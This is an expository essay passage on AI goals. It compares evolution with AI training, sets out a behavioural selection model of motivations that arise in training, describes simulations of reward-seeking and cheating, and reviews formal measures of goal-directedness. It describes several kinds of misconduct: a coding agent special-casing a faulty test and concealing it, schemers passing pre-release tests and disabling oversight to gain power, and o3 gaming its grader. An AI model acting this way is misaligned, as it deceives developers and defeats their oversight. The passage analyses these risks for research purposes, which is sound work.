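The squirrel and the chatbot miss their targets for different reasons. The squirrel could not aim at fitness because it has no concept of it. Language models mostly do not have this limitation. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* notes that Claude Opus 4.5 can give an excellent definition of genetic fitness, or list what people would want in an improved dog. The chatbot misses its target because its training data do not separate two aims, and understanding both aims better does not change that.

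### Genomes, brains and networks

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that natural selection shapes a brain only through its genome, while gradient descent sets a network's weights directly. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* puts the human genome at 3 billion DNA bases, or about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. Gradient descent corrects billions or trillions of weights with every batch of text.

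They think the difference makes matters worse. A small genome can't encode a complete guide to when lying is safe, so selection sometimes produced real honesty and real friendship as simple ways to make an animal look honest and friendly. A large network can store a vast number of conversational patterns, so training has less need of that shortcut. *Selective breeding as a better analogy* reaches the opposite conclusion, because correcting every weight should remove bad behaviour far more efficiently than waiting for a lucky mutation. The two points are compatible, since gradient descent may determine behaviour more precisely wherever developers measure it and still put fewer constraints on what produces that behaviour.

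Alex Turner would drop the comparison to evolution and instead compare AI training to how a person learns within a lifetime. The brain has a reward system, and people acquire values by learning from rewards and predictions. Turner argues that this process is much closer to AI training because, in nearly every respect in which the brain differs from an AI system, evolution differs more.

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that evolution differs in structure from AI training because it works on two levels. Selection changes genes across generations, and each brain learns within a lifetime. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while selection makes one small change to the balance of genes. What a person has learned is lost at death, except for the part passed on through culture. Even if only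 one part in 10,000 is passed on, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as the genes. Pope mainly argues against the prediction of a "sharp left turn", a sudden jump in an AI system's abilities after which the methods that kept it aligned stop working. Human abilities did jump once culture began to accumulate, but AI companies do not train billions of learners from scratch and delete them, so Pope sees no reason to expect a similar jump from the same cause. Pope also concludes that people's indifference to genetic fitness is no evidence about the goals of AI.

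Even if training is compared to learning within a lifetime rather than to evolution, a trained system may still fail to aim at its training objective. Turner also holds that people do not simply pursue the reward signals in their own brains, and counts this as billions of cases in which reward and goal differ. Turner's lesson is more hopeful, though, because learning from reward within a lifetime is the only process known to produce human values.

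Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, disputes that the brain is the closer match, observing that a neural network has separate phases of training and use, whereas people do not.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy* compares AI training to dog breeding. Breeders and AI developers both choose what to reward and in what surroundings, whereas nobody chooses what the human brain finds rewarding, which sometimes includes cruelty. Over some ten thousand years with people, dogs have acquired smaller adrenal glands and lower levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and many breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. According to the essay, this is only partly reassuring, because a superintelligent dog might decide to replace human beings with better owners.

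Another problem is that human evolution happened only once. Pope imagines a car company whose cars explode because it used landmines as hubcaps. Other engineers who know the cause learn nothing about their own fuel tanks from these explosions. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects that the same standard would rule out most arguments from past cases.

Experiments with CoinRun already showed, under controlled conditions, that a learned goal can differ from the reward. Human evolution also shows that intelligence does not automatically remove that difference, since people discovered that selection for reproductive success had shaped them and mostly did not make reproductive success their aim. But a single case can't show how common an outcome is, so human evolution gives little support to the claim that strange goals are *likely* in AI systems. That claim needs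 evidence from training itself.

### Whether organisms or genes have goals

It is not obvious that evolution, or anything it produced before minds existed, has a goal, yet people often state the argument as a mismatch between evolution's goal and ours.

Samir Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) distinguishes two ways biologists talk about agents. Some treat an organism as an agent whose traits all serve the goal of leaving descendants. Others treat natural selection itself as an agent, "Mother Nature", who picks the best design. Okasha defends a version of the first, provided the organism's traits evolved to serve the same goal. An organism meets this condition less well if some of its genes increase their own transmission at the expense of others, for example by getting into more than half of its sperm.

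Richard Dawkins applied the language of agents to genes. An organism dies, but copies of its genes can last for a very long time, so a biologist can ask what would help a particular gene to spread, as if the gene were planning it. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, stress that this "selfishness" is a metaphor, and that selfish genes can build generous animals. They also show that the metaphor sometimes adds little. Breeders' preferences already explain the floppy ears of cocker spaniels, though it is not strictly wrong to say that the dogs' genes manipulate breeders by producing ears that people find irresistible. Boudry and Friederich think talk of selfish genes explains something mainly when no intelligent being is doing the selecting.

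The argument from evolution depends only on the claim that knowing what a process selected for does not tell us what its products will pursue once their surroundings change. This claim does not require evolution to have a goal. The designers of an AI system, by contrast, do have a goal, and the trained system can fail to serve it.

### Selection inside a single network

The *behavioural selection model* (December 2025) applies the idea of selection to the contents of one network instead of a species. Its basic unit is the *cognitive pattern*, a computation inside an AI system that affects the system's actions in some contexts. A pattern has influence to the extent that the system would act differently without it. When training reinforces an action, the patterns that produced it gain influence. Some patterns are *motivations*, which favour whatever actions the system expects to lead to a certain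 outcome.

The model's main example is a coding agent trained by reinforcement learning. The reward for each task is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from a *reward model*, a second network that judges the agent's work. To predict whether a motivation will gain influence, one works out what it would lead the agent to do and follows the consequences along a causal chain. The agent's actions determine the test results and the score, these determine the reward, and the reward determines how much influence each motivation will have when the company releases the agent. That influence then has further effects, such as power in the outside world.

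Suppose one of ten tests is faulty because it demands a wrong answer. The reward model gives up to five points and takes one off whenever the agent reports a problem.

| Motivation | What the agent does | Tests passed | Reward model's score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the developers what they want | Writes a correct program and reports the faulty test | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| Get reward | Adds a special case for the faulty test and keeps quiet about it | 10 | 5 | 15 |
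| Gain power in the long run | The same, so as to keep its influence until release | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Pass tests, and please whoever reads the work | The same | 10 | 5 | 15 |

Three families of motivation therefore do equally well in the model. *Fitness-seekers* want reward, or influence over the system's later behaviour, for its own sake. *Schemers* want something that this influence would bring about, so they pursue reward as a means. *Kludges* are mixtures of narrower drives that together produce highly rewarded behaviour. The motivation the developers intended does worse because their reward was flawed.

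These three families can't be distinguished by watching the agent in training, because they produce the same actions and the reward depends only on actions. The differences appear after training. An agent that wants reward may keep acting as though it were still in training. A schemer would look for chances to gain power, perhaps by disabling oversight. An agent with a mixture of drives might do nothing unusual on a task without tests to pass or a reader to please.

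Developers can sometimes create a situation in which the families behave differently, for example by credibly offering the agent a high reward for doing something harmful. An agent that wants only reward would accept, even though the developers would then train the tendency away. A schemer would have reason to refuse so that the company would still release it, and its refusal would look like good behaviour.

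Reward does not determine which of the three motivations develops, so other influences must. The network's starting point matters because current language models still behave much as pretraining left them, and a model cannot earn reward for a behaviour it never tries during training. Varied training tasks favour broad motivations, because a general desire for reward is useful in an unfamiliar task, while a narrow drive has to be learned again. Pressure for speed favours narrow drives, which involve less reasoning. It also favours reward-seekers over schemers, who have to work out why reward serves their plans.

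Another argument is that far more long-term goals would lead to scheming than there are forms of reward-seeking, so a schemer might seem more likely. Critics reply that this count can't show which is more likely without evidence about which goals networks tend to learn. The point about starting behaviour has the most direct experimental support of these arguments, as the simulations and the small experiment below suggest.

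Companies also test a model before release and change the training if they dislike the results. This adds another round of selection, which favours some motivations over others that did equally well in training. Tests can expose an agent that pursues any reward it can get, but a schemer has a reason to pass them. Whether testing favours good motivations or well-hidden bad ones depends on how easily a model can fool the tests.

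A 2026 clarification kept this structure but made clearer that the diagram represents the actual consequences of a pattern's actions, including the pattern's own survival. According to the clarification, the largest omission is the possibility that an AI system reflects on its motivations and revises them, which could matter more than reward. Many human motivations come from culture rather than genetic selection, and AI systems that share memories or exchange messages could similarly acquire motivations from one another. Their motivations could then change after release, when the original training is over.

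The model has the same weakness that Shah's twitching robot illustrates. It defines motivation so broadly that any behaviour can be attributed to one, even a desire to close every bracket in a program. The model organises predictions about behaviour, and a successful prediction does not show that the network contains a part corresponding to the motivation.

### When reward-seeking takes over

*Physics of RL* turns part of this reasoning into equations. It divides an agent's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about how to get reward and those in which it relies on ordinary skill. If p is the share of attempts with such reasoning, then

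expected reward = p × (average reward with the reasoning) + (1 − p) × (average reward without it).

Suppose the agent uses the reasoning in 1 per cent of attempts (p = 0.01), and its reward averages 0.6 with the reasoning and 0.4 without. Training pushes the agent towards the reasoning with a strength of p(1 − p) times the difference between the two averages, or 0.00198. If p were 0.5, the push would be about 25 times as strong. Reward-seeking therefore starts slowly even when it helps. Meanwhile, the other 99 per cent of attempts improve the agent's ordinary skill, and if the average without the reasoning reaches 0.6 before reward-seeking becomes common, the push disappears.

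Training on many kinds of task can change the outcome. If reasoning about reward carries over from one task to another and ordinary skills do not, every new task strengthens that reasoning. In the simulations, which covered up to 10,000 tasks, reward-seeking prevailed once the number of tasks passed a threshold. Each tenfold drop in the reasoning's starting share raised the threshold by roughly the same factor.

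This result follows from the assumptions that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as ordinary skill. *Physics of RL* presents the result as a hypothesis and proposes experiments on language models to measure both the advantage and the transfer. If the assumptions hold, the trend towards more varied training would make reward-seeking more likely.

Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* focuses on the starting point of training. The simulated system chooses among a few options, and each option has a number that sets how likely the system is to choose it. Training changes that number in proportion to the option's probability × (its reward − the average reward), which is the formula from the replicator equation.

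Two options with equal rewards differ only in their probability, so the one that starts out more probable increases its lead. If one is a good motive and the other a bad one, their starting probabilities determine which comes to dominate.

Geodesic also simulated a task in which honest work succeeds 80 per cent of the time and cheating always succeeds, so their average rewards are 0.8 and 1. Suppose the system starts by working honestly in 30 per cent of attempts, cheating in 5 per cent and failing in the rest. The average reward is 0.29. The formula gives 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.153 for honest work and 0.05 × 0.71 = 0.036 for cheating, so honest work grows much faster. Once honest work reaches 95 per cent and cheating is at 5 per cent, the average reward is 0.81, which is above the 0.8 for honest work. The formula then gives −0.0095 for honest work and +0.0095 for cheating, and the system starts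 to shift towards cheating. A good starting point can delay this shift, but with enough training cheating takes over because its reward is higher.

The simulations were less predictable when the system learned from small random samples of its own attempts, as real systems do. In some runs, the system happened to cheat early and never recovered, even when it started from a point that was safe on average.

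In a further simulation, one motive led to success everywhere and another only in training. Runs that started with different mixtures of the two looked identical throughout training, but only those that started with more of the reliable motive did well in new conditions.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) produced the same effect in a real language model with one billion weights. They put the label "A" or "B" in front of multiple-choice questions and trained the model on 1,500 examples of two characters. Alice answered correctly under label A and refused under label B, and Bob did the reverse. The model then played each character about half the time.

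Reinforcement learning then trained the model on 480 questions, all with label A, and rewarded only correct answers. The model became Alice nearly every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to zero on the same questions under label B. The model could still answer the questions under label B, but training had selected Alice, who refused to. Training under label B instead had the opposite effect.

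In a variation with years as labels, training on tasks from 2025 left the model performing poorly on tasks from 2026, and training on the 2026 tasks did not help with tasks from 2027. Continuing to train a system after release may therefore fail to correct behaviour that depends on the date.

The experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues shows that reinforcement learning can work mainly by selecting among dispositions that a model already has. The researchers planted the characters themselves, so ordinary training may not produce such cleanly separated policies.

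The best evidence for reward-seeking in a large model is still the o3 study. In tests designed to elicit it, Højmark and colleagues found that two versions of the model reasoned openly about their grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent, so some of those actions came without any open reasoning about the grader. But the study followed a single training run, so we cannot tell from it whether the reward-seeking came from variety in the tasks, the starting point or something else.

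### Selection among AI systems

The selection discussed so far happens during training, where reward determines which computations in a network gain influence. Companies and customers also select among finished systems, copying and building on some and abandoning others. The two processes can favour different things, so evidence about one may not apply to the other.

Hendrycks (2024), in *Introduction to ML Safety*, argues that competition among AI systems meets the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Individuals must vary, some must leave more successors than others, and successors must resemble their predecessors. AI systems vary, people adopt the fitter ones, and developers carry features over by copying a model, adapting it or imitating its behaviour. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, so Hendrycks expects competition to produce AI systems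 that deceive people and seek power.

Boudry and Friederich accept that the conditions hold but reject the conclusion. Dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals because breeders kept aggressive ones from reproducing. Evolved selfishness usually comes from *blind* selection, in which nobody chooses which creatures reproduce. People decide which AI systems to develop, copy and release, so the systems are in this sense domesticated. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and leaving offspring. Designers also borrow ideas from rival products and make large changes at once, which makes AI development even less like typical biological evolution.

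A domesticated system can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army might select AI systems for how well they kill. Breeders can also get results they did not want, as when new varieties of potato turned out to be poisonous. Boudry and Friederich admit that designers also understand deep learning poorly, but hold that this does not make selection favour selfishness.

Hendrycks replies that competition will weaken human control, as companies hand over more decisions to AI to keep up with rivals. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power became safer under competition because customers, regulators and courts punished accidents. These cases show that competition need not erode safety, but they are less reassuring about AI. Customers can only select for qualities they can see, and they may never notice that an assistant is flattering or misleading them,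 as they would notice a crash.

A selfish system that understood how people were selecting it could also pretend to be obedient. Boudry and Friederich call this objection close to circular, because the system would have to be selfish already. That is a fair answer to the claim that *market* selection creates selfishness. But under the behavioural selection model, selfishness could also arise during training, where a schemer could gain influence before any customer could choose between systems. Boudry and Friederich do not rule out such cases, but they deny that natural selection would be the cause.

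They agree with Hendrycks about one situation, in which AI systems begin to copy themselves without human permission and compete for computing power and money. Nobody would be choosing which systems survived, so blind selection could favour those that resist being switched off, whatever their original training had rewarded.

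## Attributing goals from behaviour

In the behavioural selection model, a coding agent that wants reward, one that wants power and one with a mixture of narrow drives all take the same actions and get the same score. Someone who sees only the actions needs a way to choose among goals that explain them equally well, and to tell whether the agent has a goal at all.

### Why behaviour leaves the goal open

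Reinforcement learning searches for a policy that earns as much of a given reward as possible, while *inverse reinforcement learning* searches for a reward that would explain given behaviour. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) describes the full set of reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. For every policy, this set includes a reward of zero everywhere. With that reward, a robot that drives to the lamp and a robot that turns in circles both earn the maximum, which is zero.

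According to *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), zero reward is consistent with an agent's behaviour after any series of experiments in any environments, so watching the agent for longer does not rule it out.

Even if researchers rule out a reward of zero everywhere, many other rewards fit the same behaviour. Suppose a system always takes the key in the game with the coin and the key. It may value the treasure behind the door at 10, which makes the key worth 9 after discounting, or it may value the key itself at 9 and the treasure at 0.

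Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, show that an observer can recover an agent's reward, up to a constant, under two conditions. The agent must choose somewhat randomly, picking better actions more often but not always, so that its choices show how much better one action is than another. The observer must also see the agent act on the same reward with two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments.

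A second discount factor helps distinguish a system whose goal is the treasure from one whose goal is the key itself. Suppose the odds of choosing the key over the coin are e raised to the difference in their values. For both systems, a discount factor of 0.9 makes the key worth 9 and the coin 1, so the odds are about 2,981 to 1. With a factor of 0.5, the key is worth only 5 to the system whose goal is the treasure, and its odds fall to about 55 to 1. The other system's odds stay the same.

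This method assumes that the agent is pursuing some reward and that the observer knows how the agent turns values into choices. It cannot show whether the agent is pursuing a reward at all.

### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a measure of how far a system behaves as if it were pursuing a goal. The measure is based on Dennett's intentional stance, on which attributing a goal is justified if it helps to predict behaviour. The paper defines a decision as goal-directed towards a utility function to the extent that assuming the system is optimising that function allows people to predict the decision well.

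To calculate the measure, an observer takes three steps:

1. Choose a decision to study, something it might be aimed at, and a utility function over the possible results.
2. For every level of success the system could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves exactly that level. This policy assumes nothing about the system beyond how well it does.
3. Find which of these policies best predicts what the system actually does, and subtract the accuracy of guessing at random.

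The result is called *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG, because entropy is a measure of randomness:

MEG = maximum over p of E[ Σ ( log p(d | s) − log(1/k) ) ]

Here d is a decision, s is what the system observes when it makes the decision, and k is the number of options. The policies from the second step are the candidates for p. The sum covers all the decisions, E is the average over the system's actual behaviour, and the logarithms are natural. For a single decision, each candidate has the form

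p(d | s) = e^(βU(d, s)) ÷ sum of e^(βU(d′, s)) over all the options d′,

where U is the expected utility of an option. The number β sets how reliably the policy picks the better option. At zero the policy chooses at random, and below zero it prefers the worse option.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the measure with a mouse that sees a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right, with equal probability, and moves one way. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it has a utility of −1. Suppose the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best candidate also gives this move a probability of 0.8, which requires β to be log 2. The average logarithm of its predictions is

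0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50.

A random guess gives log 0.5, or −0.69. The difference is 0.19.

| Mouse | How often it gets the cheese | MEG for the cheese |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the cheese | 100% | 0.69 |
| Usually goes to the cheese | 80% | 0.19 |
| Always turns left | 50% | 0 |
| Moves at random | 50% | 0 |
| Usually avoids the cheese | 20% | 0.19 |
| Always avoids the cheese | 0% | 0.69 |

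A mouse that always turns left is perfectly predictable, but assuming that it wants cheese does not help predict what it does. A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high for goal-directedness as one that always finds it, because neither result is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that anyone who objects to these equal scores can give a negative score to policies that do worse than chance.

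Doubling all the utilities leaves the score unchanged. The highest possible score rises with the number of decisions, so ten choices between two options could give a score of up to 6.9. A high score is therefore evidence that the behaviour is not due to chance, and a longer task can provide more of this evidence.

Observers who don't know what goal a system might have can search a class of utility functions for the one that gives the highest score. MacDermott and colleagues tried this in CliffWorld, a grid of forty squares in which an agent has to reach a goal at the end of a cliff edge while wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. They made the goal region between one and four squares long and measured the best policy for each length. They also trained a small neural network to find a utility function that explained the policy well.

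| Length of goal region | MEG for the actual reward | MEG for the best function found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal region is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of aiming at it. The policy also always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a function that assigned value only to those squares predicted it better than the actual reward did. The goal that best fits the behaviour here is therefore narrower than the one the policy was optimal for. The search can also miss the best function, as it did with a single goal square, where every function it found scored lower than the actual reward.

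MEG can't distinguish ends from means in some important cases. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant target only through some intermediate state, it scores at least as high for the intermediate state as for the target. They consider this an advantage because observers can find evidence of a long-term goal without watching the system for a long time. But a system that takes the key only to get the treasure would then score at least as high for having the key as for having the treasure.

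### Agents and devices

MEG compares a goal with random guessing, but a system that beats random guessing may still have a simple mechanical explanation. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) presents an earlier test that directly compares a mechanical explanation with a goal-based one. A *device* is a rule that turns inputs into outputs. An *agent* is a goal together with a tendency to choose the best actions for it, apart from occasional errors. The test starts each explanation at a probability of one half, then updates these probabilities with Bayes' rule according to how well each explanation predicts the observed actions.

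Orseau and colleagues applied this method to a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The devices chose each move from the contents of the square in front and the previous move, which allows about 10¹⁴ rules. Each agent had one of the balloons as its goal. The odds below follow from the reported likelihoods.

| Path of the triangle | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
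|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The inefficient path gave stronger evidence of an agent than the direct one because it was longer and the balloon was hard to reach by simple reactions. Another path headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. It counted as an agent's only when the test allowed for occasional changes of goal.

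The result depends on how simple each explanation is, and a system can be assigned a goal even if it does not plan. Orseau and colleagues give the example of a network in the go-playing program AlphaGo that plays well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of weights, but "it wants to win" is short and predicts a great deal. For a thermostat, the mechanical and goal-based descriptions are about equally short.

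*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) raises two problems for this approach. When a system makes only one choice between two options, its behaviour is too simple for a goal to provide a simpler description. The test also depends only on what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is perfect for stopping the water, so the test could wrongly classify it as an agent.

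### Acting differently in a different world

Kenton and colleagues instead define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock would stay the same if the pipe were wider. A company that sets a price to maximise profit would change it if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to cost.

They explain the definition with another mouse, which stands on ice between two squares. It moves the way it intends with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

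0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. An experimenter can now move the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or change the ice so that the mouse slips three times out of four. Either change makes left the better choice. A mouse that learns of the change and switches to left is an agent on this definition, and one that keeps choosing right is not.

The same method can separate ends from means. Suppose the experimenter changes the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese. If the mouse then stops adjusting to changes in the ice, it cared about its position only as a way to get cheese. MEG does not make this distinction, because it uses only the mouse's behaviour in one fixed world.

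Applying the definition requires an experimenter who can change how the world works and a system that has a chance to learn of the change. MacDermott and colleagues add that the method depends on labelling some variables as "mechanisms", meaning the rules by which other variables behave. The same situation can contain an agent when these labels are used and no agent when they are left out. But they accept that experiments like these might distinguish true goals from spurious ones that only fit behaviour in familiar conditions. In CoinRun, for example, moving the coin showed that the network had not been aiming for it.

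### Testing the product and the process

None of the three tests requires knowing how a system was trained, so an observer can apply them to a network trained by gradient descent, a genetic algorithm or reinforcement learning, as long as its decisions affect something measurable. The tests apply more broadly than Butlin's account and sometimes give different results. For example, a perfect image classifier with 1,000 categories has a MEG of 6.9 if the target is a correct label, which is ten times the best mouse's score. On Butlin's account, the same classifier has functions but no goal.

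The tests can also give nearly opposite results for a training process and the system it produces. Orseau and colleagues' test would usually favour the device explanation for a training run, because the update rule is short and predicts every step. A skilled network is more likely to count as an agent, because its weights are hard to describe and its apparent goal is simple. Kenton and colleagues instead count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, because it would produce a different policy if the environment changed. They generally do not count the finished policy as an agent, because its weights no longer change. Similarly, a thermostat would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler, but a system that included its designers would.

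Suppose someone swaps the lamp robot's controls, so that the command for a left turn now turns it right. A finished network from any of the three methods would keep sending the old commands. If training started again, reinforcement learning and a genetic algorithm would find the new commands, because both use scores that depend on where the robot ends up. Gradient descent on the old labels would produce the old network again. It would adapt only if the teacher changed the labels, and then the teacher would have to count as part of the agent. This test separates the training methods in close to the same place as Butlin does.

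Language models may be an exception to the conclusion about finished systems. If a user tells a model that a command now does the opposite, the model may choose a different command even though its weights have not changed.

MEG applies to a training run if each update counts as a decision and performance is the utility. In the example with one weight, a gradient method that can step up or down always steps up and scores 0.69 per step. For the simple evolutionary procedure that Whitelam and colleagues studied, the decision is whether to keep a mutation. It keeps every helpful mutation and 96 per cent of the harmful ones, so it makes the better choice 52 per cent of the time. It scores less than 0.001 per step, although on average it moves the weight by almost the same amount as gradient descent would. The calculation would be impractical for a network with billions of weights.

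| Test | Finished network | Training process |
|---|---|---|
| MEG | Applies to any policy that can affect the target | Applies in principle, but the score depends on what counts as a decision |
| Agents and devices | Often an agent, if its goal is simpler than its mechanism | Usually a device, because the update rule is short |
| Causal definition | Generally not an agent once its weights are fixed | An agent for reinforcement learning and, by the same reasoning, for genetic algorithms; for labelled examples, only if the labels respond to what actions do |

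### Whether language models use their abilities

A mouse might reach the cheese only 80 per cent of the time because it is not very interested in cheese, or because its sense of smell is right only 80 per cent of the time. MEG is 0.19 in both cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by comparing a system's results with what it could achieve if it used its abilities fully:

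goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

A score of 1 means the system made full use of its abilities, and 0 means it did no better than chance. The mouse with the poor sense of smell scores 1 if it always follows its nose.

The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a random error of about 10 per cent. There were four main tasks:

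- Build the tallest possible tower from two blocks after measuring them.
- Given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- Divide the blocks in the same way and then build the towers, although each action has a 20 per cent chance of being replaced by a random one, and irrelevant text from Wikipedia sometimes appears.
- Do all of this without being told the heights.

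Each model attempted every task 30 times for each number of blocks. The researchers also tested the skills separately, such as estimating one block's height or building a specified pair of towers. They used these results in 10,000 simulations of each task to estimate how well the model would do if it fully used its skills. With five blocks, for example, two chosen at random have an average combined height of 15 centimetres. If a model measures well enough to average 17.4 centimetres but actually averages 16.8, it gains 1.8 of a possible 2.4 centimetres over random choice and scores 0.75.

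Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but they still seemed to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built a poor pair of towers without remeasuring them.

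High ability did not guarantee a high score. GPT-4 and GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it did not reach its full ability.

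The shortfall could also arise because models do worse in long conversations. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the separate steps in a single conversation of similar length. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length does not explain most of the shortfall.

The method assumes a model tries harder on short tasks than on long ones, and that it understands how the separate skills combine. It also measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would discourage repeated measuring. A model could therefore score low because it is pursuing another goal, not because it lacks goal-directedness. The researchers ran the tests in March and April 2025, so the scores are weak evidence about current models.

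### Objections to the measures

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Several of their objections use variations of the example of the mouse and its cheese.

If there is no cheese in the grid, every path is equally good for finding it, and a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering at random. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that any system would count as goal-directed towards anything it cannot affect. But MacDermott and colleagues prove that maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is zero for any utility function a system cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed.

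That reply wrongly treats MEG as a share of the maximum. A score of zero means the behaviour provides no evidence of the goal, and MacDermott and colleagues say that a lack of evidence need not mean a lack of goal-directedness. The problem of someone searching for the Holy Grail remains, since a mouse could be looking for cheese that is not there. The causal definition suggests putting cheese in the grid and seeing whether the mouse's behaviour changes.

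A variant of the example replaces the cheese with a black hole that the mouse will fall into whichever way it goes. Random movement is again as good as any other way of reaching it. Rajcic and Søgaard think the proof may not apply here, because the mouse's choices lead to different positions along the way, even though these have the same utility. The reasoning behind the proof still works, however. If every policy achieves the same expected utility, the only candidate for predicting the mouse is random choice, and the score is zero. The score could rise above zero if the utility function also counted how soon the mouse reached the hole, but then the mouse's choices would affect its utility.

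A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, any food, or an end to its hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. One can always make the description of a goal more specific by adding a condition that makes no difference to the behaviour so far.

Further tests, such as offering the mouse bread, can settle some of these questions but not all of them, because there is always another condition to add. The same problem arises with people. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of someone who believes they left a keycard at home. There may be no fact about whether they believe it is on the bed, in a cupboard or in a coat pocket, yet the belief still explains why they go home to look for it. Likewise, a goal can be definite enough to predict the behaviour that matters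 without being definite in every detail.

With a second mouse in the grid, each mouse's best move can depend on what the other does. If one sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to decide whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse may also reason about how the other is reasoning about it. MEG uses diagrams of a single agent in an environment that does not respond strategically. Game-theoretic methods can handle several agents, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

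An observer could hold the second mouse's policy fixed and measure only the first mouse. This would show whether the first mouse is pursuing cheese given how the second behaves, but not how the two would adapt to each other. That adaptation may matter most for AI systems that negotiate or work in teams, so this objection is harder to answer than the first two.

Rajcic and Søgaard would instead put several agents in realistic simulations and watch how features such as persistence develop, without assuming that each agent has an internal goal. They accept that existing measures can be useful in suitable settings if people state the assumptions behind them. They also admit that a simulation may become outdated as people find new uses for AI. Researchers using this approach would still have to decide which features to watch for.

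### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this doubt from goals to agency in general. They start from the conditions for agency that Barandiaran and colleagues set out, which they divide into four, and argue that nobody can judge any of them without first making a choice that the system itself does not settle:

- *Boundary*: a person holding a stick can count as one system with or without the stick. A learning program can likewise include its whole neural network or only the last few layers.
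- *Source of action*: on the causal definition, whether a system originates its actions depends on which variables the observer includes in the model.
- *Goal*: every system fits some goal. A rock could have the goal of convincing observers that it is a rock. The observer needs a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations, to decide which goals are meaningful.
- *Adaptation*: a fixed policy responds differently to different inputs, which is adaptation in one sense. It also responds to the same input in the same way every time, so in another sense it never adapts.

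A set of these four choices is a *reference frame*. Abel and colleagues conclude that a system has agency only relative to such a frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a precise definition of frames and a formal proof to later work.

They describe the choices as arbitrary, but the result is fixed within a given frame. The mouse that always turns left scores zero if the target is the cheese and 0.69 if the target is the left-hand square. These scores do not conflict, and anyone who repeats either calculation will get the same answer. Speed also depends on a reference frame, and speed limits can still be enforced. However, physics has exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, and no such rules exist yet for agency.

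Some frames are also better than others for a given purpose. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power might be a principle for choosing one, though they do not settle which principles are defensible. For example, a developer deciding whether to release a coding agent wants to know whether the agent will interfere with safety monitoring. That purpose determines which variables belong in the model. If the developer chooses them before seeing the results, it is a question of fact whether a goal helps to predict interference. The attribution becomes arbitrary only if people can change the frame afterwards to get the answer they want.

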